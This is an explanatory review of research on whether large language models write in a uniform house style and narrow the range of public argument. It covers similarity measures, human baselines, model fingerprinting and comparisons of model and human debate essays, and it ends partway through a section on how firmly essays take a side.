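# Uniform style in AI writing and its effect on public argument

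## What is claimed and how sameness in writing is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce prose by predicting how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, readers, editors and linguists have complained that this prose has a house style, with vocabulary, sentence patterns, tone and layout that recur by default whatever the subject. Some critics add that people who use these models are adopting the style, and that public argument is narrowing as a result.

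Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models. Asked for a short description of a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the same answer: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Qwen models are closely related, so their agreement is perhaps less surprising than that of DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

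People now do a good deal of writing with such models. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 17% of Americans use AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% the August before, though 51% still never do. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 web pages that the Pew Research Center sampled in July 2026. Writing is a shrinking share of ChatGPT requests. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, used OpenAI's data to report that writing, a category that includes editing, translation and fiction, made up 21.4% of consumer messages in September 2026. But the total number of messages is much larger than in 2024 (OpenAI passed one billion active users in 2026, as CTV News reported), so the number of writing requests may well have grown. OpenAI's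 *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts, where people presumably write a lot.

### Four claims

The complaint about uniform writing contains four separate claims:

1. Answers from different models, and repeated answers from one model, resemble each other more than texts by different people do.
2. Human writing and speech are drifting toward features typical of models.
3. As a result, people are making a narrower range of arguments and citing a narrower range of sources.
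4. Models write alike because of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another, but the inference is rarely safe. Even if models write alike, people may ignore the style, edit it out, or come to dislike it. Published text can also change while people's own habits stay the same, because some of it now comes straight from a chatbot. Linguists have therefore turned to conversational podcasts, where they can more safely assume that a person chose the words. Several words that ChatGPT overuses have become more common there too. But Tom Juzek, a computational linguist at Florida State University, cautioned in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that causality is "really hard to show". The words might have become more common anyway, and Juzek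 thinks models are more likely to speed up existing changes than to start new ones.

A change in wording would not show that the range of arguments has narrowed. Two columnists can both use "delve" and "underscore" and still disagree on every important point. Columnists with very different styles can also take their reasons from the same press release.

Similarity between finished models cannot show whether post-training caused it. Models might also write alike because their makers gather much the same text from the web, or because one company's training data contains output from another company's model. Jiang and colleagues raised both possibilities but could not choose between them, because the makers of the leading models do not publish the details of their training. Testing whether post-training is the cause requires comparing the same model before and after it.

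### Style and content

Style here means words, syntax and layout. Content means the main argument a text defends, the reasons and evidence it gives (its sub-arguments), and the sources it relies on. Readers attend to both. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of model answers, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form. Similarity in meaning affected the overall ratings more, but similarity in form also affected them, even when pairs were equally similar in meaning.

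Style and content are hard to keep separate in practice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models to revise student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. One student had concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, told to correct the grammar and leave the content alone, changed the premise to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This nearly reverses the student's meaning and no longer supports the conclusion. The model also removed "perhaps". This is a single example, which the researchers picked because it is striking, but it shows that a request about style can lead to a change in content.

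### Repetition, likeness and shift

"Uniform" can also mean several things. One model may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Different models may give nearly the same answer. Or the average text may change, for instance toward longer sentences, without the texts becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen openly downloadable models from 2024 to 2026 and found that the newer models repeated themselves more but were less like one another on most of the measures that changed.

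The simplest way to detect a shift in the average is to count words. Researchers compare how often a word such as "delve" occurs per million words in model and human answers, or in papers from 2024 and 2020. Juzek and Zina Ward looked for words that had spiked in scientific writing for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. Requiring both screens out words like "pandemic" that rise when the world changes. Word counts are transparent and work on millions of documents, but researchers can't tell from them which authors used a model, and a change in the average doesn't show whether writers have become more alike.

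Testing whether writers are becoming more alike requires a measure of spread, usually the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five writers' sentences average 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 words. Their mean is 20 and the variance is 32. If each writer adds four words per sentence, the mean rises to 24 and the variance stays at 32. The group has drifted, but its members differ as much as before. If each instead moves halfway toward 20, the figures become 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. The mean is still 20, but the variance has fallen to 8. This is convergence, and a study that reported only means would miss it.

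Researchers can treat many other features the same way. The 25 measures that Qiu and colleagues used include vocabulary richness, the proportions of different parts of speech, the use of lists and headers, punctuation, and stock openings and closings.

### Embedding similarity

Two texts can make the same point in different words, and neither word counts nor variances will register it. Most studies of sameness therefore rely on embeddings. Software turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The software's makers train it so that texts with related meanings get arrows pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

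cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose each text is represented by two numbers instead of a thousand, with text A as (3, 4) and text B as (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 would mean exactly the same direction, so A and B point in almost the same direction. If text C is (−4, 3), the sum for A and C is −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine is also 0. To score a whole set of answers, researchers average the cosines of every possible pair. Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs.

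Embedding similarity scores follow subject matter fairly well but hardly reflect form. In the rating study by Qiu and colleagues, they had a correlation of 0.417 with people's judgments of meaning, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. A method that matched the two answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.606. The embedding score's correlation with judgments of form was only 0.140, too low to tell from chance in a sample of 90. The researchers had edited some answers to vary their form while keeping their meaning, which would tend to lower this correlation. But in the full set of 500 pairs from which the 90 came, the embedding score was again only weakly related to whether two answers matched in their use of lists (0.139) or in length (0.075), two of the features people had noticed most when judging form.

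Similarity scores can be misleading. One pair in the study had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for form.

A high embedding score is evidence that two essays share a topic and rough meaning. It is poor evidence that they share a house style, and it does not establish that they give the same reasons. To compare the reasons, someone has to label those in each essay and count how many appear in no other essay.

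### Why a score needs a baseline

A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two texts is high only if other pairs of texts usually score lower. These other pairs are the baseline.

Jiang and colleagues took fifty answers per question from each model and found that the average similarity among them exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different questions, and texts about different things will be less similar. They describe this range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

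In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed many of the same answers using a stricter comparison. They looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. For the original study's best-known example, which asked for a metaphor about time, one answer might call time a river and the other a thief. Unrelated pairs had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Pairs with different ideas had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

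Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter baseline also has a weakness. Models wrote all the answers in it, so if a shared style makes any two model answers on a topic more similar, the baseline already includes that effect. Removing it requires human answers to the same questions.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied such a comparison. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and they drew fifty answers per prompt from each of 23 openly downloadable models. With the same embedding software throughout, the average similarities were:

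| Who wrote the two answers | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The largest gap, 0.200, comes from comparing answers from one model with answers from several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most of us hear from many people but consult the same chatbot. That is a reasonable argument about influence, but a fair test of whether models write alike compares different models with different people, and there the gap is 0.093. Some of this smaller gap may also come from length, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. The researchers cut every answer to 500 characters to see whether length mattered, and the gap barely changed, but they report that check only for answers from the same model.

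Each of the other claims needs its own baseline. Showing that human writing has drifted requires writing of the same kind from before November 2022, and some idea of how it was already changing. A claim that argument has narrowed requires arguments that people made on the same question without a model. To show that post-training is the cause, researchers have to compare the model with its base model, the version before post-training.

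Human baselines are also getting harder to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three prompts, but they dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

### How an assistant is made

Training starts with pretraining. Developers repeatedly adjust a neural network to better predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may just as easily continue with more questions, because text on the web often does.

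Everything after this is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests, along with good answers written by people or other models, and train the base model to imitate those answers. Preference tuning comes next. The model produces two answers to a request, and a person (or, increasingly, another model) picks the better one, many thousands of times. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answers more probable. Many developers finish with another round of reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, where a program can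 check the answer without relying on anyone's taste.

The preference stage may make writing more uniform because it can turn a slight preference among raters into a fixed habit. If raters chose the answer with a bulleted list 55 times out of 100, a model tuned purely to win as many of these comparisons as possible would produce the list every time, even though raters preferred a paragraph in the other 45. According to the Reuters Institute, Juzek and Ward suspect that something similar happened with words like "delve".

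Supervised fine-tuning could do much the same, if the example answers are themselves alike. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* prints answers from successive stages of OLMo 3, a model whose makers release the intermediate versions, to a request for a metaphor involving time. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 3 wrote *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026)

Before preference tuning, the answer already used a river metaphor: "Time is a river, quietly carving the depths of our lives". After direct preference optimization, the wording was more dramatic, and the river had become "unchainable, relentless, carving canyons". In the larger OLMo 3, however, the river already "winds relentlessly" and carves canyons after supervised fine-tuning alone. Single answers like these prove little, since the same version might write something else on the next try.

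## Comparing models with one another

Other models besides OLMo also compare time to a river. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, rivers dominated the 1,250 answers. The request was one of 100 in their main test, which they drew from a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed to GPT-4. About 58% of the requests in the collection are for creative writing and 15% are for ideas. The requests are in English, and the researchers kept only those of 200 characters or fewer, so the results describe what models write when someone gives them little information. A person who pastes in two pages of notes might well get a less generic answer.

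Answers from different models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. The average cosine similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which had described the iPhone cases in the same phrases, scored 0.81. OpenAI's models and the larger Qwen models tended to score high even against models from other companies.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question, picked out the fifty most alike, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the fifty came from about eight models. If every model had its own stock answer, all fifty might come from a single model.

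The metaphor request became the study's best-known example. The researchers reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

### What the models compared time to

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account against 2,150 answers the original team had shared, 50 from each of 43 models. They also collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

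The two clusters came from a map on which each answer was a dot and similar answers lay close together. An embedding has far too many dimensions to draw, so the map shows only the two directions along which the answers differ most. For the 2,150 shared answers, these two directions accounted for only about 18% of the variation, so what looks like one cluster on the map may be several that overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three grouping methods on embeddings with many more dimensions and got 4, 5 and 42 groups. The number of groups depends heavily on the method, and some of the methods do return two if their settings are coarse enough.

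Reading the answers is a better test. The researchers had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, record what each answer compared time to. As a check, a separate model run labeled 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. Its main label matched one of them for all 100 new answers and 96 of the 100 original ones.

| What the answer compares time to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
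|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns may not add up to 100% because some answers offered several metaphors and others chose rare ones that are not listed. Only a small minority of answers in either set used the weaver, so the description of two clusters was wrong. A single metaphor dominates, which makes the answers, if anything, more uniform than that description suggested.

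Of the 750 new answers, 617 gave exactly one metaphor. Among these, 85.1% chose a river, 5.2% a pickpocket, 3.9% a weaver and 3.6% a sculptor, and everything else came to 2.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize such a distribution by its effective number, which is how many equally common metaphors would give the same amount of variety:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers that use a given metaphor, and the sum runs over all the metaphors. Two metaphors with half the answers each would give 2. The 617 answers from 15 models give 1.86, so they contain slightly less variety than an even split between two metaphors.

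Most of the rarer metaphors came from 132 other answers that offered a list to choose from. Five models wrote such lists. Three of the five, all versions of Gemini, did so more than 80% of the time, while OpenAI's models never did. The lists do give the user alternatives, although 79 of the 132 included a river.

Time is also an unusually favorable example for showing that models think alike, because their answers are much less similar on most of the other topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other topics before collecting any data and had Claude sort 100 answers on each topic by their core idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 42% for travel and 36% for friendship. For silence, food, hope, beauty and nature, it was 23% or 24%.

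The models diverge much further when they have more freedom. In *LLMpedia* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski had three models write encyclopedias from memory. Each started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about whatever subjects its own articles linked to. When the researchers compared the first 120,000 subjects from each, the three models had only 7.3% in common. This procedure magnifies small differences, since one unusual link early on can lead to thousands of articles that the other models never reach. Still, the result shows that models that answer a short question similarly can choose different subjects in a large project.

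Answers from newer models are not obviously more varied than those from older ones. Across the twelve topics, answers from the same newer model had an average similarity of 0.805, consistent with what Jiang and colleagues reported for older models.

### What the similarity scores are compared with

Even 24% may be high if a hundred people asked for a metaphor about food would rarely have the same idea. The similarity scores are hard to judge for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers with different ideas, but this solves only part of the problem. They identified the different ideas by running grouping software on the answers to 50 questions and by having Claude read answers to 15 of those questions.

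| Pairs of answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to grouping software | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a run with min-p sampling, a setting meant to add variety. The shares were at least as high with ordinary settings. A score above 0.7 is very weak evidence that a pair shares similar ideas, since most pairs with different ideas also reach it. A score above 0.8 is somewhat stronger evidence, because far fewer of those pairs reach it.

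Cosine similarity is also a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. In data labeled by Claude, a randomly chosen pair of answers with the same idea scored higher than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The fifty most similar answers came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many models would be expected if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Fifty answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so they would include 25 × 0.875, or about 22, of the 25 models. If the models never overlapped, all fifty answers would be expected to come from a single model. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which means that answers from the same model still tend to cluster. No one has measured the equivalent figure for 25 people who each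 wrote fifty answers.

The lack of human answers for comparison matters most for the river metaphor. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and many would presumably do so if asked for a metaphor today. If a set of models produces "river" nine times out of ten, the models may have narrowed to one idea, or they may be reproducing a human habit fairly faithfully. Word-for-word identical answers are ambiguous in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often match one another too.

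Neither team has human answers to these questions. The best substitute so far is the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues, in which different models resembled one another more than different people did. The size of that gap may differ for other prompts, but the finding suggests that part of the effect would likely remain after comparison with a proper human baseline.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026 and no longer present the randomly paired answers "as a baseline". In their discussion of limitations, they also concede that the contrast between river and weaver "may oversimplify" creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation in creative answers.

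### Whether a model keeps its style when the task changes

Embedding scores mostly reflect meaning, so the results so far are mainly about ideas. A model could produce the same idea every time and still express it in many styles. Testing for a house style requires changing what the model writes and checking whether the style stays the same. For public argument, the obvious test would be to have one model argue both for and against the same proposal, then check whether its two essays are more alike in style than essays by people who disagree about it.

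The encyclopedia project comes closest to comparing models with one another. Besides the large runs, Saeed and Razniewski had their three models write about 27,000 articles on ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Each model wrote in a neutral scientific role, a left-leaning role and a conservative role. They then compared how often the articles used function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which depend little on the subject. The cosine similarity of these word frequencies between roles was 0.96 to 0.98.

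Scores of this kind are high for almost any two English texts, so a high score doesn't establish near-perfect persistence. For example, one writer might use "the" 6 times per hundred words, "of" 3 times, "and" 3 times and "but" 0.4 times, while another uses them 5, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.8 times. The second writer uses "but" twice as often, which a reader might notice in an argument, yet the cosine between the two lists is 0.99 because the most common words dominate the calculation. Encyclopedia articles also have a conventional tone that human contributors are supposed to adopt even if they have strong political views. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a model would keep the same style when arguing opposite sides on an opinion page.

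Giving a model a political role does change its vocabulary. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compared a "conservative" persona with an "open" one, using 500 answers for each combination of prompt and persona. Pairs of words such as "traditional" and "roles" or "established" and "norms" were more common in the conservative answers, while pairs such as "power" and "dynamics" or "dismantle" and "systems" were more common in the open ones. This is good evidence that personas affect framing. But people with such views use these words to state their position, and a model could swap one set for the other while keeping its sentence patterns, tone and neat closing summaries.

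Models can change those habits too if someone describes the style they should use. *PersonaFactory* (2026) gave a model a description of a persona to adopt, with a style chosen to suit the conversation. The model followed instructions as well as before, and 75.7% of its replies were recognizably in the intended style, but only 37.6% kept the same content. When the model instead restyled its replies after writing them, 96.9% kept the same content, but only 67.1% were recognizably in the new style. So a user can override the house style, with some risk of changing what the text says.

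Most people who ask for a draft don't describe their own style, and many probably couldn't. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who needed texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some of the texts themselves, and an OpenAI model drafted others from their notes. The researchers compared the texts using style embeddings, which, unlike ordinary embeddings, are trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever the subject. By this measure, the model's drafts for different people were more alike than the texts people wrote alone.

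Baumler and colleagues found no sign that the model had picked up a participant's style from the notes. They hadn't asked it to, and bulleted notes contain few clues about how someone writes, so the study tested the model's default behavior. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) set a harder test of ability. It gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to say, then used two authorship-recognition programs to check whether the result could pass as that person's work. The models still struggled. A style that someone can name, such as "terse and informal", seems much easier for a model to adopt than the unstated habits of a particular writer.

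### Telling the models apart

Different models may have different styles, even if each tends to keep its own. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues sent the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 of these per model to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort texts into categories. On the remaining answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

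The researchers then removed one feature after another to see what the classifier relied on. Some models use more lists and bold type than others, but telling four smaller, openly downloadable models to write in plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. A limit of one paragraph and 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly affected accuracy, so much of the difference between models lies in which words they use and how often.

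The classifier was still more than 90% accurate when trained on answers that another model had paraphrased or translated, so the models must differ in what they include as well as in word choice. When Sun and colleagues had language models describe the differences, the descriptions were that ChatGPT tends to explain in detail and Claude is more concise and direct.

Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, got even better results by training three different classifiers and accepting an answer only if all three agreed. They tested the system on 200,000 texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI families. It declined to answer for about 1% of the texts, and roughly one in 800 of its attributions was wrong. All three researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text, so they have an interest in such results.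 However, the accuracy is in line with what Sun and colleagues found.

Bitton and colleagues also tested the system on models that were not in its training data. The three classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of texts from Microsoft's phi-4 and on every text from xAI's Grok-1. The researchers take this as a sign that these models have their own styles. That is plausible, although classifiers can also disagree simply because a text is unlike anything in their training data. The researchers also say that fingerprints survive when people ask a model for a different writing style, but they cite earlier work for this and report no test of their own.

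The differences persist in newer models and in political writing. For *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyze political statements under the same instructions. A small classifier then had to identify the author of each analysis, or recognize that it came from some other model. On analyses of 24 statements absent from its training data, it scored 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some clues were easy to spot, such as the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which GPT-5.2 used in nearly all its analyses.

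Other clues were much less obvious. Dietrich asked two language models to identify the authors without showing them any examples. Claude was right 70% of the time, and Llama did no better than chance in a small sample. After seeing 40 labeled examples, Claude was right 99.6% of the time. A casual reader who occasionally sees these models' writing, without labels, may perform more like Llama than like the trained classifier.

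### How models can be distinguishable and still alike

These classifiers rule out the strictest version of the complaint, that all models write in one identical style, but they do not show that the styles are far apart. Software can tell two models apart when the difference between them is large enough compared with the variation among each model's own texts. That same difference may still be small compared with the differences among people, in which case the models are alike by human standards.

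Suppose that model A uses an average of 5.0 commas per hundred words and model B uses 5.3. Individual texts vary around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. The best one can do with this single clue is to attribute every text with fewer than 5.15 commas to A and the rest to B, which is right only 56% of the time. But a classifier can combine many clues. If it has k independent ones, each separating the models by d standard deviations, and the variation follows a bell curve, its accuracy is

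accuracy = Φ(d√k / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. With d = 0.3 and 100 clues, this is Φ(1.5), or 93%. Real clues overlap, so a classifier would need more of them, but it has thousands of words and phrases to work with.

Suppose that two typical people differ by 1.5 commas per hundred words, and by a similar margin on all the other clues. They are then five times as far apart as the two models on every measure, but the classifier still identifies the models 93% of the time. High accuracy is therefore compatible with models writing alike.

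The fingerprints seem to consist largely of small differences. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, by McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, analyzes machine-written text from four datasets and describes "slight differences in the frequency" of certain words and grammatical forms. Simple classifiers that counted short sequences of words and parts of speech could detect them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the models apart, and also measured how much the wording of their answers overlapped. On this measure, 1 means that two answers use exactly the same words. Two answers from the same model scored 0.66 on average and two from different models scored 0.50, so each model repeats its own vocabulary more than it matches another's. The researchers did not calculate a score for two people answering the same prompts, so it is unclear whether 0.50 is high.

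Studies that include human writing suggest that models as a group write somewhat differently from people. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which measurements of style perfectly separated machine text from human text in some settings. The measurements also showed clusters among the models, with Llama 3.1 especially distinctive. Models could be perfectly separable from people without being similar to one another, because they could differ from human writers in different ways. Determining how much less the models vary would require texts by several models and several people on the same question, scored on the same measures of style.

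## Comparing model essays with human essays on the same questions

Researchers have compared the arguments in model and human essays on the same questions, but not the style. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected essays by people and by five models on the same public controversies, then counted how often the writers in each group made the same argument.

The human essays came from the New York Times and Boston Review, a US magazine of politics and ideas. In Room for Debate, a Times feature that ran until 2018, invited contributors each wrote a short essay on a question such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The researchers sampled 195 of these debates, which contain 1,039 essays with a median length of 352 words. They also used 61 Boston Review forums, in which commissioned writers respond to a lead essay. The 448 responses have a median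 length of 1,150 words. The researchers excluded questions whose answers would change within about a year, because the training data of a much later model would include information that the contributors could not have had.

One advantage of the Times debates' age is that nobody could have submitted chatbot text in 2018, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their own participants of doing so.

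The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions:

- In the default condition, a model saw only the debate question. For the Times debates, it wrote as many separate essays as there were human contributors.
- In the diversity condition, it wrote the same number of essays in one go, with instructions to vary their positions, reasons and structure as much as possible.
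- In the position-guided condition, it received one contributor's main argument, professional background and tone, and wrote an essay as that person.

In every prompt, the models were told to write a "public-facing response essay" that was "grounded in evidence and reasoning". They had to write as if on the original publication date, without hindsight, and could not search the web.

### How the researchers counted unique arguments

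A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to a one-sentence main argument and a list of sub-arguments, usually four or five. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labeled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. For example, two essays on seafood matched as strongly overlapping because both argued that people should eat species lower in the food chain, though only one also called for regulation and transparency. Two essays that argued for the same outcome by different means would overlap only weakly.

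An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its own group, where one group is the human essays on a question and another is the models' essays. Large groups offer more chances of a match than small ones, so the researchers calculated the share of arguments that would be unique in random samples of equal size:

unique rate = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

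Suppose there are six essays and we sample three at a time. Each essay can then appear with C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of other essays. If it matches none of the others, it is unique in all ten cases and scores 1. If it matches one, six of the ten pairs leave that one out, so it scores 0.6. If it matches two, only three pairs leave both out, so it scores 0.3. Suppose one of the six essays makes an argument that no other essay makes, two share a second argument and three share a third. The unique rate is the average score, (1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3) / 6, or about 0.52. For main arguments, the researchers used samples of five, or fewer if a debate had fewer than five contributors.

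These results depend on Gemini's labels, which were about as reliable as a person's for main arguments. One researcher checked its summaries of 30 human essays and found every main argument correct and no important sub-argument missing. Two researchers also judged by hand whether the main arguments in 100 pairs matched. They agreed with each other on 90% of the pairs, and Gemini agreed with each of them on 93%.

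The hand-labeled pairs included no sub-arguments, which may be harder to match. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models were good at recognizing which side a debate argument took, but much less reliable at matching it to a particular opinion when several overlapped.

### Main arguments

| Share of arguments that were unique | People | Models, default condition |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
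| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The gap in main arguments between people and models is very large in the Times debates and still large in the longer Boston Review essays, where people had the higher rate in 58 of the 61 forums.

In the cleanliness debate, all five models argued that Americans should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors said much the same. Among the others, one wanted better teaching of hand washing, one traced the obsession with cleanliness to nineteenth-century social pressures and advertising, one pointed out that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, and one saw religious purification as a search for the sacred.

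The models' shared answer is sensible, as it usually was across the Times debates. The models mostly converged on one of the answers people had given, and 77% of their main arguments matched at least one made by a human contributor to the same debate.

Some of the apparent sameness may come from the summaries, which Gemini wrote. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models produced arguments that combined support for better government technology with concern about democratic accountability. Kim and colleagues point out that all five arguments also open with the word "While", but that wording comes from Gemini's summaries. Gemini also opened its summary of a human contributor's argument in the same debate with "While". The models share the balanced position, but the shared opening may reflect how Gemini writes summaries.

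A more serious difficulty is that the 3.4% covers only some of the essays the models wrote. Each model wrote several essays per debate, and the researchers kept only the most typical one from the largest set that made the same argument. Each human contributor wrote one essay, which counted whether or not it was typical of that person.

Using each model's most typical essay can greatly lower the share of unique arguments. Suppose every model makes argument A in 60% of its essays, and in each of the rest makes an argument that appears nowhere else. Each model's most typical essay would argue A, so the unique rate would be zero. With one random essay from each of the five models, about 42% of the arguments would be unique. Real models probably vary less than this, given how often they repeat themselves on short questions. Still, the 3.4% rate is best read as showing that different models make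 the same argument most often. The gap between people and a random selection of model essays is likely to be smaller.

Models tend to take the same default positions across many ways of asking. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 requests that real users had made for essays, articles, song lyrics and other texts, and applied each to 212 political issues. Another model labeled each resulting text as for, against or neutral. The researchers then scored how much each pair of models differed in their mix of stances, from 0 for identical mixes to 1. Among eight models from 2024, no pair had an average difference above 0.02. The two clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others. The researchers collected no human texts, so the study does not show how much people would have agreed on the same requests.

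Studies of other tasks have also found less variety in models' answers than in people's. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standardized creativity tests to people and a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays by Moon and colleagues (2025), in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The gap between models and people that Davey and colleagues measured held in every language except Basque, in which the human answers were more alike. None of these studies repeats the debate comparison, but they make it less likely that its result is limited to opinion essays.

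### How firmly the essays take a side

Of the Times debates, 97 asked a question with two clear sides. People supported the proposition in 49.7% of their essays and opposed it in 43.1%. The models supported it more often, in 56.1% of their essays, and opposed it in 34.5%. Their essays were also less firm, with Gemini labeling 63.4% of them as strongly for or against, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. The difference is modest, and the labels are somewhat unreliable, since the one researcher who checked them agreed with 14 out of 20.

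The *IssueBench* results make the difference more believable, because they show models hedging even when the request specified a side. GPT-4o-mini typically also mentioned drawbacks on 77 of the 212 issues when asked to write about something "being good", and benefits on 86 when the request was negative.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. A model then wrote another paragraph from each person's rating of the proposal, notes or full draft, and the person could edit it. Readers who did not know how the paragraphs were written judged the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the people behind them 7.8 points more confident.

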